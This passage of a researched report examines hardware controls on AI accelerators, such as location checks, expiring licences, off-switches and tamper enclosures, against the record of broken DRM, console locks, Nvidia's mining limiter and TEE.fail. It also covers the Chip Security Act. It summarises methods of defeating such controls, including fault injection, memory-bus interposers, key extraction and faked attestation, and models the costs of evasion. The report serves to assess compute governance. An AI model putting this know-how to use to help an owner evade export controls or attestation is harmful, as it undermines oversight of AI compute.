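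Steil noticed that hackers were breaking the protection on newer devices faster, and attributed this to growing interest in hacking. In his 2010 table, the median time to a hack is about 5 months for devices launched from 2000 to 2004 and about three weeks for those launched from 2005 to 2010. Three of the six devices in the later group are Apple products, so the difference may partly reflect how many people wanted to hack an iPhone.

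### Does motive matter more than design?

HDCP and SGX are good evidence that how long a protection lasts depends partly on how much attackers need to break it. The HDCP master key appeared almost nine years after researchers published the flaw, and the attack on PowerDVD, which relied on SGX, came more than four years after the Foreshadow attack on SGX. In both cases, pirates had other ways to copy films.

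Steil's argument about Linux on the PlayStation 3 supports the same conclusion, though he conceded in his 2010 talk that correlation is not causation. An editorial at GamesIndustry.biz objected that many people had been trying to break the console long before Sony removed Linux, some of them for money, but accepted that the removal had provoked hackers.

Different motives can't easily explain why the Xbox 360 lasted so much longer than the first Xbox. Pirates and Linux users wanted to break both consoles equally, and some of the same people worked on both. Hackers broke the first Xbox in six months but took almost six years to break a fully updated Xbox 360. There is also some evidence that hackers didn't simply ignore the Xbox One. Gaasedelen said it had stayed unhacked for years despite attempts by researchers, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console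 Reportedly Hacked* (2026), although it isn't clear how serious those attempts were.

In pay-TV, the effect of better design is hard to separate from the effect of attackers' motives. In the mid-1990s, pirates cloned each new card within months. Operators later built secret ciphers into the cards' processors, so an attacker had to reverse-engineer thousands of gates. Anderson says this left only a handful of laboratories that could do it. But the industry then gave many of those laboratories consultancy work or sponsorship, which changed their motives too.

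### Does the weakest licensed device set the time?

This rule fits CSS and AACS, where one badly protected software player exposed films that every other player was protecting. A console made by a single company can fail in a similar way because it also runs other companies' software, and the Switch 2 jailbreak needed only one suitable app.

Weak devices did not always lead to a quick break, as HDCP and SGX show. Any forty suitable device keys were enough to compute HDCP's master key, and weak devices were on sale long before anyone published it. With SGX, PowerDVD had been accepting vulnerable PCs for years before the public break. The weakest device determined how little work a break would take, but the break did not happen until someone wanted to do that work.

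The rule also fails for the PlayStation 3's signing keys, which were not in any console, weak or strong.

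## What would controls on AI chips ask the hardware to withstand?

The owner of an AI accelerator with a hardware-enabled mechanism might want to use the chip in a country where its use is forbidden, or for a bigger training run than a treaty allows. As with a console, defeating the mechanism on one chip doesn't automatically defeat it on the next. But a data centre may hold tens of thousands of accelerators, so its owner can afford to spend far more than a console owner on finding a method that works on all of them.

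Most of these mechanisms don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through computing hardware by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

### What each control depends on

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds. If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the signer must be closer to the server than Shenzhen is. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion can also cause a delay.

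The location check only locates the key that signs the response. An owner who extracted a chip's key could ship the chip to Shenzhen and use an ordinary computer in Singapore to sign the responses, much as the SGX.Fail team signed attestations for code running outside an enclave.

RAND, an American research institute, described a usage licence that cuts an accelerator to 1% of its performance if the owner doesn't renew it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that manufacturers might add a similar check to existing accelerators through a firmware update. The check would rely on the chip accepting only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and refusing older versions. They warn that the most common physical attack on such a chip is to replace the firmware and disturb the voltage as the chip checks the signature. Attackers used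 similar fault injection against the startup checks of the Xbox 360 and Xbox One.

Compute metering counts the arithmetic a chip performs, so that a regulator can tell whether a training run exceeded a limit. Nvidia's widely used H100 accelerator already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile owner. A meter for large training runs would also have to add up the work of many chips without counting any of it twice.

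The researcher James Petrie worked on the two most ambitious proposals. One puts a separate guarantee processor next to the accelerator and seals it in an enclosure. The other spreads thousands of small off-switches across the accelerator itself.

### Thousands of switches or one guard

Each off-switch controls a circuit that the chip needs. The switch holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch stops its circuit and the chip starts to produce errors. To top up the allowance, the owner needs a licence signed for a random number that the switch generates each time, so an old licence won't work again. The switch checks the signature with a public key fixed in the silicon.

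An attacker who reads that public key can use it only to check licences, not to sign them. The private key that signs them stays with the issuer, as Sony's signing keys did. The design uses ECDSA, the same signature method as the PlayStation 3. If the issuer leaked its private key or made a mistake like Sony's, anyone could license the chips. The issuer couldn't replace the public key in chips it had already sold, though a designer could include spare keys in advance.

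With thousands of switches, cutting out one doesn't free the chip. How much the repetition helps against fault injection depends on whether the attack must succeed on all the switches at once. Suppose a voltage drop makes any one switch accept a false licence 1% of the time, roughly the success rate of each glitch in the Bliss attack on the Xbox One. The chance of 10,000 independent switches all accepting it at once would be effectively zero. But if each switch that accepts it keeps its new allowance and failures carry no penalty, the attacker can repeat the glitch. After about 1,400 attempts, the chance that any switch had yet to accept a false licence would be less than 1%. The switches also share a design, so a logical flaw in that design would affect all of them.

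The guarantee processor instead sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it checks the data passing through and can block work that breaks the rules. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network interface, the part that exchanges data with other accelerators. Large training runs need many connected accelerators, so the processor could enforce limits on those runs without relying on what happens inside each chip.

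Ansari calls this processor a single point of failure, and in the hardware it is one. The advantage is that engineers can defend one small area instead of circuits spread over the whole chip. The proposal does divide authority, since the processor would accept new rules only if enough members of a fixed group, which could be governments, approved them. Its designs would also be open, so that outsiders could look for back doors. These measures protect against an abusive or careless issuer, but they don't help if the owner gets control of the processor.

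### Size, cost and readiness

| Proposal | What the owner must not copy or alter | Published estimate | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The chip's signing key | Several dozen landmark servers; under $1 million over several years | Near-term in software |
| Expiring licences | The licence check and the issuer's private key | Similar to a scheme Intel already sells for unlocking processor features | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D against hostile owners |
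| Compute metering | The counters | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | The processor's keys, and its place in the data path | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, if built in | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | The switches and the issuer's private key | Under 1% of an H100's transistors | Requires R&D |

An off-switch needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 switches need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too low, because smartcard makers have found that protection against glitches and power analysis takes up considerable space. Even if that protection tripled the size of every switch, the total would be only 1.5%. The extra power and design work might be a bigger obstacle than the area.

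Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a built-in guarantee processor to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers began work in December 2026, the process would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

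Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large data centres by 2027, so they also considered adding parts to finished accelerators. A third party could make these parts without redesigning the chip, but an owner might find them easier to disconnect, and somebody could divert accelerators before the parts were fitted. They roughly guess that developers would accept added costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support.

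### Sealing an accelerator

Some enclosures already resist skilled attackers. The IBM 4758, a security module used by banks, earned the US government's highest rating for cryptographic modules, and Anderson's group never broke it physically. A tamper-responsive enclosure for an accelerator could wipe the chip's keys when someone tampers with it, as the 4758 does, and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure would only have to leave traces for an inspector to find.

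Bank modules are much easier to seal than AI accelerators. They do a modest amount of work on short messages, whereas an accelerator produces hundreds of watts of heat and exchanges data with its neighbours at very high speed. Wrapping an accelerator completely would trap the heat, but any opening for a cooling pipe or cable is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling, fits ordinary server racks and barely slows the connections between accelerators. An enclosure that covers more of the server also has more surface to monitor.

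Maintenance also conflicts with tamper protection, because a technician who opens a server to replace a faulty part does much the same thing as an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest either designing for regular maintenance or setting up data centres to tolerate some failed hardware. The first option needs a way to admit only authorised technicians, and the second means throwing away accelerators that an ordinary repair would have saved.

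False alarms would be expensive as well. If a data centre had 100,000 accelerators, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, a system that destroyed the chip on every alarm would lose about two chips a week. With a tamper-evident seal, a false alarm would mean an extra inspection.

An enclosure also needs its own power source to react to tampering while the server is unplugged. It would keep the owner away from most pins, but the owner could still attack through connections that have to remain outside, such as the power supply. Designers would have to filter or monitor whatever came in through those connections.

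### Companies, armed groups and states

Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" means little without saying who will attack it, and divides attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Ansari expects them to look for weak firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit mistakes in the licence check. Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust can in principle stop such attacks, and the H100 has versions of both. But they were designed for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and RAND found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

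Well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them could also use physical methods on selected chips. Ansari lists voltage glitching and measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions, for which anyone can buy equipment.

States have laboratories that can strip a chip down, probe it and rewire it with an ion beam. Ansari thinks that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible, even for a state. Ansari is more worried about a state planting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

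The console record suggests that Ansari puts fault injection too high up this scale. Gaasedelen was new to glitching when he broke the Xbox One, and a company with a thousand accelerators could hire someone like him. If companies keep to logical attacks, it will probably be because they have more to lose, like the television makers that kept paying for HDCP licences after the master key was public.

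Ansari's point about states holds only if each chip has its own secret. If chips share a secret, like the one in the Nvidia cards that led to the HDCP master key, a laboratory would need to extract that secret only once.

### Evidence or prevention?

Ansari concludes that the right standard is tamper evidence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. A control should cost companies and non-state groups more to defeat than to obey. A state that attacks its own chips should leave traces that an inspector can find.

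This is more promising for data centres than it was for devices in people's homes, because inspectors could visit a data centre and would not need to examine every chip. If an owner had altered 1% of its accelerators, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An owner who wanted to train a large model in secret would have to alter many chips, so sampling would be effective against the most serious cheating.

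The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips freely, recognise an altered one, and arrive before the owner can move it. Ansari reports that there are no technological obstacles to ordinary inspections. But another group of researchers judged that the strictest audits are not yet feasible. These would involve short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware. Inspectors would also have to know how many chips the owner has, which is one argument for a registry.

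Tamper evidence can only deter an owner who fears being found out. Petrie and Aarne accept it for checking what an owner has already done, as long as nobody could secretly alter a large number of devices, but not for enforcing promises about the future. A state that openly leaves a treaty keeps the chips and has no reason to hide broken seals. The enclosure can hold such a state to its promise only if it disables the accelerator before the state can extract a key or cut out the guarantee processor.

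That is a much harder requirement than Ansari's. The guarantee processor's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible, but they admit that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years. RAND also thought such mechanisms needed more research before they could stay secure in an adversary's hands. In the meantime, a tamper-evident version would be useful for any agreement whose members want to stay in it.

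A control strong enough to make a state keep an agreement would also give that state a reason to attack it. A remote off-switch lets whoever signs the licences shut down another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. Steil's hobbyists attacked consoles that wouldn't run Linux. A government that depended on foreign accelerators would have a far stronger motive, even if it did not plan to break any agreement. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might reduce that motive, but nobody has worked out this arrangement in detail.

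### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are considering a far more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and aims to detect AI chips that smugglers have diverted to China and other restricted countries. The original bill (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) also described a possible benefit for buyers, since better detection might allow larger and simpler shipments to partner countries.

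The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government $12 million up to 2031. In June its sponsor offered a revised version as an addition to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). That text would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre accelerators, which could be any of the following:

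- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by a trusted company, normally American, that it still controls all the chips (the text calls these attestations, though people make them and not chips)
- location checks through a landmark server, using software or firmware
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

Its deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

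| Deadline | Step | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 4 years | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

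Rehman (2026) noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 bill had allowed 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objected that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. The June text is also weaker than the committee's on reporting. The committee's text required the final rule to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" such a duty.

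The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require off-switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A location check under this law would therefore depend on the keys and firmware protections that accelerators already have, some of which researchers have attacked. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and Commerce can waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much. The two-year assessment must estimate what it would cost to defeat each possible mechanism on a large scale. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the console locks or SGX before they went on sale.

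In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Foster is right, his account concerns only whether Nvidia can make a chip report its location, not how hard it would be for an owner to fake the report.

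By July the Senate's version of the defence bill was expected to include the Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks. The White House opposed all three, according to Semafor. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the bills, and lawmakers expected to release the final text within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The options and deadlines could still change until the text is released.

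On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

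## What has already been broken on graphics chips and server processors?

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that slowed down when its owner used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is the closest commercial precedent for restricting what an AI chip can be used for. Miners earned new coins by making computers perform huge numbers of repetitive calculations, called hashes. Graphics cards were good at this, so miners bought them in bulk and left few for gamers.

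### Nvidia's mining limit

The first card with the limit, the GeForce RTX 3060, went on sale on 25 February. Its driver, the software that lets the operating system use the card, looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, according to Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021).

Smith and Cutress (2021) doubted in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that the mining limit would last. They compared it to DRM and noted that miners would have to hack only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. Nvidia told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explained that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

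Owners could get around part of the limiter without hacking it because of an operational error, like Sony's repeated random number. In March Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter, and the cards accepted it because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported the mistake on 16 March, 19 days after the card's launch. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and did not expire. Some of the limit survived because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because a separate check on the card's connection to the PC still worked.

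Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake on cards it had already sold, so it put a revised limiter in new ones. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have a limit from late May 2021.

By August miners had got back to 70% of full speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) credits the mining company NiceHash, while PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* credits the program NBMiner. Miners could also use a card's full capacity by mining two currencies at once. On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp listed only two exceptions, both models with a third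 version of the limiter. Twelve days later, NiceHash got those to 90%, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

| Version of the limit | First sold | Break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 February 2021 | Nvidia's own driver lifts most of it, reported 16 March 2021 | 19 days |
| Second | Late May 2021 | Miners reach 70% of full speed, August 2021 | 2 to 3 months |
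| Second | Late May 2021 | Miners reach full speed, 7 May 2022 | A little over 11 months |
| Third | 2022 | Miners reach 90% of full speed, 19 May 2022 | Under 5 months |

Nvidia itself removed the limit in October 2022, nearly 20 months after introducing it. The release notes for its new driver didn't mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then the limit had little purpose, because Ethereum had stopped using mining on 15 September.

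Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a card bought at its list price of $329 would pay for itself in 66 days. Halving the hash rate would cut that profit by at least $2.50 a day, so a miner with a thousand cards could gain about $900,000 a year by removing the limit, if prices held. The workarounds were class breaks, because they needed only software and each one worked on every card with the same version of the limiter.

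Nvidia may still have got much of what it wanted, which was to make the cards less attractive to miners. The second version of its limit held people who mined only Ethereum to about 70% of full speed from August 2021 until May 2022, four months before Ethereum mining ended. A regulator would need a much stricter limit. RAND's usage licence, for example, would be nearly useless if owners could restore an accelerator to 70% of its full performance.

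Nvidia's limiter also had to detect what a program was doing. Billy Tallis, commenting on the article by Smith and Cutress, thought this was harder than making a secure lock. Nvidia's task was made easier because Ethereum's algorithm was public and changing it would have disrupted the whole currency. AI training takes many forms, and an owner can rewrite a program to disguise the training. A control that had to detect training would probably be easier to evade than a meter that counted all arithmetic.

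### An AI chip sold as a mining card

Nvidia also made cards solely for miners. One of them, the CMP 170HX of 2021, used the same chip as the A100, an AI accelerator for data centres, but Nvidia had disabled much of it. Owners of one version could use only 8 of its 80 gigabytes of memory.

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that a program had raised the cards' usable memory to 64 gigabytes without any changes to the hardware. On 10 November, a developer known as Kate published a method for recovering the rest, using fault injection to get past the electronic fuses that determine which parts of the chip work. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that she recovered all 80 gigabytes on nine of the ten cards she tried, and that she also turned on processing units Nvidia had disabled.

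The hack requires an owner to solder each card and then make repeated attempts for one to 48 hours, and a mistake can ruin the card. But *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) put the cost at only $8. According to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026), other owners had repeated the hack by early December, though the results varied from card to card. How the modified card compares with a real A100 is less clear, because *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) pointed out that the claim that it is faster rests on a single benchmark.

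Nvidia's restrictions on this card lasted about five years, but for much of that time few people had a reason to remove them. Interest grew when a memory shortage made other cards with enough memory for AI very expensive. Tom's Hardware priced the mining card at $250 in August. By November it cost $2,500, compared with $20,000 for an A100, according to the site's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*.

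Kate's hack shows that a hobbyist can get past fused limits on the silicon of an AI accelerator with very cheap equipment. But Nvidia used these fuses to sort its chips into products, so it may not have defended them as well as it would defend a treaty control. The hack also doesn't show that an owner could revive an accelerator after a tamper-responsive enclosure had blown fuses to disable it, because Kate was changing the settings of a working chip.

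### What TEE.fail broke

Server processors have trusted execution environments too. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can rent part of a server without letting the server's operator read the data. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends this protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote customer checks two signed statements, one from the processor about the software in the virtual machine and one from the GPU about its own state.

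In October 2025 a team that included Genkin and Garman, who had worked on the PowerDVD attack, showed that an owner could fake this assurance. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which an owner has. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000, using second-hand supplies and simple soldering irons.

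Intel's server processor encrypts memory with a method that always turns the same data into the same encrypted result. The team exploited this weakness to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. Intel's earlier design for PCs was stronger but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

The machine was fully updated and Intel's system rated it as trusted, so this attack, unlike the one on PowerDVD, would have worked even against a service that refused unpatched machines. The team also extracted the master key of the blockchain service Secret Network, as SGX.Fail had done in 2022.

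With the Intel key, the researchers could sign a false statement that a virtual machine was running under TDX. They then presented a statement from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while their work ran without any of the promised protection. The researchers explained that Nvidia's system uses the processor's protected virtual machine as its "trust anchor" (quoted in SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

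| Part of the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Host processor's memory encryption | The team extracted secrets despite it |
| Host processor's attestation | The team could sign false statements |
| GPU's attestation | The statement was genuine but came from another computer |
| GPU's signing key and silicon | The team did not extract the key or open the chip |

A location check on AI chips would survive TEE.fail if it relied only on the GPU's own signature, because the attack did not extract the GPU's key. But the attack could deceive a regulator who relied on the host processor to report which program was running.

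### Physical attacks are out of scope

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says the research doesn't change the company's position on such attacks, and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

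Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that these systems are supposed to protect against physical access. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, defended them as a useful barrier against malicious software on the same machine. He thought resisting every physical attack would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of a dedicated security module, such as the IBM 4758.

Stubbs has a good case if the customer trusts the company that runs the building. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably leave the locks and guards to the provider. But Chuang and colleagues found that many services use the same processors to avoid trusting the operator at all. A control on AI accelerators would also have to work without trust in the operator, because the operator is the person it has to restrain. The manufacturers therefore exclude the attacks that a regulator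 would worry about most.

Researchers sometimes exclude physical attacks from their own designs too. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of AI models, assumes that an attacker controls the host machine's software and may try to forge the processor's statements. But it treats Nvidia's H100 as trusted and does not cover physical attacks, including tapping the memory and swapping one GPU for another. That may be enough for a company that wants to show customers which model it is running, but it would not be enough for a government checking an unwilling owner.

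Intel cannot repair the processors it has already sold. It told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption. Programmers could reduce the risk by changing their own software, but The Hacker News reported that this would probably be expensive. It also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

Some services have responded by accepting only processors that are in trusted cloud data centres or on an approved list. This helps customers who trust the data centre's operator, but it would not help a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner, unless inspectors could also visit and check for tampering.

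Even with sound hardware, attestation can fail to establish which machine a customer is connected to. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) described work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem also affected real products, including a system Meta uses for WhatsApp.

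### From reading memory to changing it

TEE.fail's device only observed memory traffic. In September 2026, another team, from three European universities and Google, announced DDRop, an attack that interferes with that traffic. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the device used in the attack costs under $200. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to install the device.

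DDRop makes the processor read old data as if it were current. The processor can't detect this because it checks that memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value. On an up-to-date Intel TDX system, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and changed the record of what software it had started with. An attacker could therefore pass off their own virtual machine as a trusted one without extracting an attestation key. The researchers demonstrated some results, including reading private memory, only in TDX's default mode. They said they would publish the device's design and the attack code.

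Other attacks from 2026 concern users who share hardware. They matter less when the adversary is the owner, who already controls the host computer and decides who else may use the GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) broke the isolation between users of the same GPU on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a processor and a data-centre GPU. GPUThor defeated the error correction in the memory of an Nvidia workstation card and used the resulting errors to take control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

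A gap in attestation on Nvidia's newer B300 systems is more relevant to controls on large training runs. Switches connect the GPUs in these systems, and the host's software can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the processor's statement and the GPU's mode, but attestation doesn't yet cover the software that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has programmed. A regulator relying on that attestation could therefore confirm that each GPU was in the approved mode, but not how the owner had connected them.

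Nobody appears to have published a way to extract the attestation key from one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That is weak evidence that the key is safe, because attackers have had an easier route through the host processor. The group that published the HDCP master key did extract a shared secret from older Nvidia graphics chips.

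## How long might an AI chip control hold against its owner?

No AI chip now on sale appears to have a control designed to withstand physical attack by its owner, so any forecast has to start from how long protections lasted on film players, consoles and server processors. Some differences between those products and AI chips favour the attacker, and others favour the regulator.

### What carries over from films and consoles

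Most console hackers had little money, but some buyers of AI chips have a great deal. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, mapped the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, one of which involves a $4.6 billion importer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) plans for a clandestine project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is up to $100,000 per chip, several times what an accelerator costs.

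The control also has to last longer than copy protection on a film. A film earns much of its money soon after release, whereas an accelerator has a working life of around three years, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

Secrecy may be the attacker's biggest advantage. The public heard about most of the historical breaks because hackers wanted recognition, customers or companionship. The owner of a data centre would gain nothing by announcing that it had defeated a control, so a regulator might keep trusting the control for years after it had failed.

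The regulator's main advantage is that an attacker has to open many devices. One compromised player is enough to release a film to everyone, but training a large model takes thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne note that in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048. The chips also have to work together reliably. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every 2.8 hours. A hack that somebody had to repeat whenever a chip restarted would be tolerable on a console but might make such a cluster unusable.

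A large number of chips is less of an obstacle when the work on each one is simple. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Ansari thinks even a state couldn't afford to attack thousands of chips one by one, so this view applies to laboratory work with ion beams but not to a job that a technician could learn in a morning.

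The owner of a data centre also risks employees talking to inspectors. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to confine cheating to a few trusted staff for this reason, though dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions deception. They think a state could keep hundreds of specialists working in secret, and could assign thousands if it had openly abandoned an agreement.

It also helps that few companies make the chips. According to CSIS, TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, so a handful of firms could put the same control into nearly every new accelerator. The DVD association had to rely on many player manufacturers, and the most careless one exposed the rest. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay this concentrated, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

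### What an attack would have to earn

A simple model with invented figures shows how these differences interact. Suppose an owner spends $20 million developing an attack and then $500 of work on each chip. An unlocked chip is worth an extra $10,000 to the owner, and a ruined one costs $30,000. If a fraction *r* of the chips is ruined, the expected gain per chip in dollars is

10,000(1 − r) − 30,000r − 500.

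| Chips ruined | Expected gain per chip | Chips needed to recover $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7,500 | 2,667 |
| 10% | $5,500 | 3,636 |
| 20% | $1,500 | 13,333 |
| 25% | −$500 | The attack never pays |

An owner of any number of chips gains nothing from bypassing the control if 23.75% of them are ruined in the process. Development costs an owner with 100,000 accelerators only $200 a chip, so making the method harder to discover would deter it little, and much less than making failed attempts destroy the chip.

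Delay also reduces the gain. Suppose the $10,000 comes in evenly over four years and the chip loses its resale value at the same rate. If the attack takes two years to develop, an unlocked chip brings in $5,000 and a ruined one costs $15,000. With 5% of chips ruined, the owner needs about 5,700 chips to break even. If the attack takes three years, the owner needs more than 13,000.

Inspections change the result more than either. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the smallest profitable attack would alter 2,667 of them. A random sample of 300 chips would have a 99.97% chance of including at least one altered chip. An owner who altered 10,000 chips would make $55 million. If the penalty were the loss of all 100,000 chips, worth $3 billion at the same prices, a 2% chance of discovery would eliminate the expected profit.

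The model is much less reassuring about governments, which may want computing power for reasons other than profit. If a government valued each unlocked chip at $100,000, it would gain $67,000 a chip even if it ruined a quarter of them. Inspectors also can't take samples in a data centre they don't know about.

With a stolen shared key, the owner would no longer have to touch the hardware, which would eliminate the $500 of work per chip and the loss from ruined chips. If the theft cost $20 million, the owner would profit after using the key on more than 2,000 chips. If somebody published the key, other owners would profit from their first chip.

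That key may be outside the chips. Even Petrie's off-switches would accept licences from anyone who stole the issuer's private key. He suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving each batch of chips a different key so that one theft would unlock only one batch.

### Forecasts for four kinds of control

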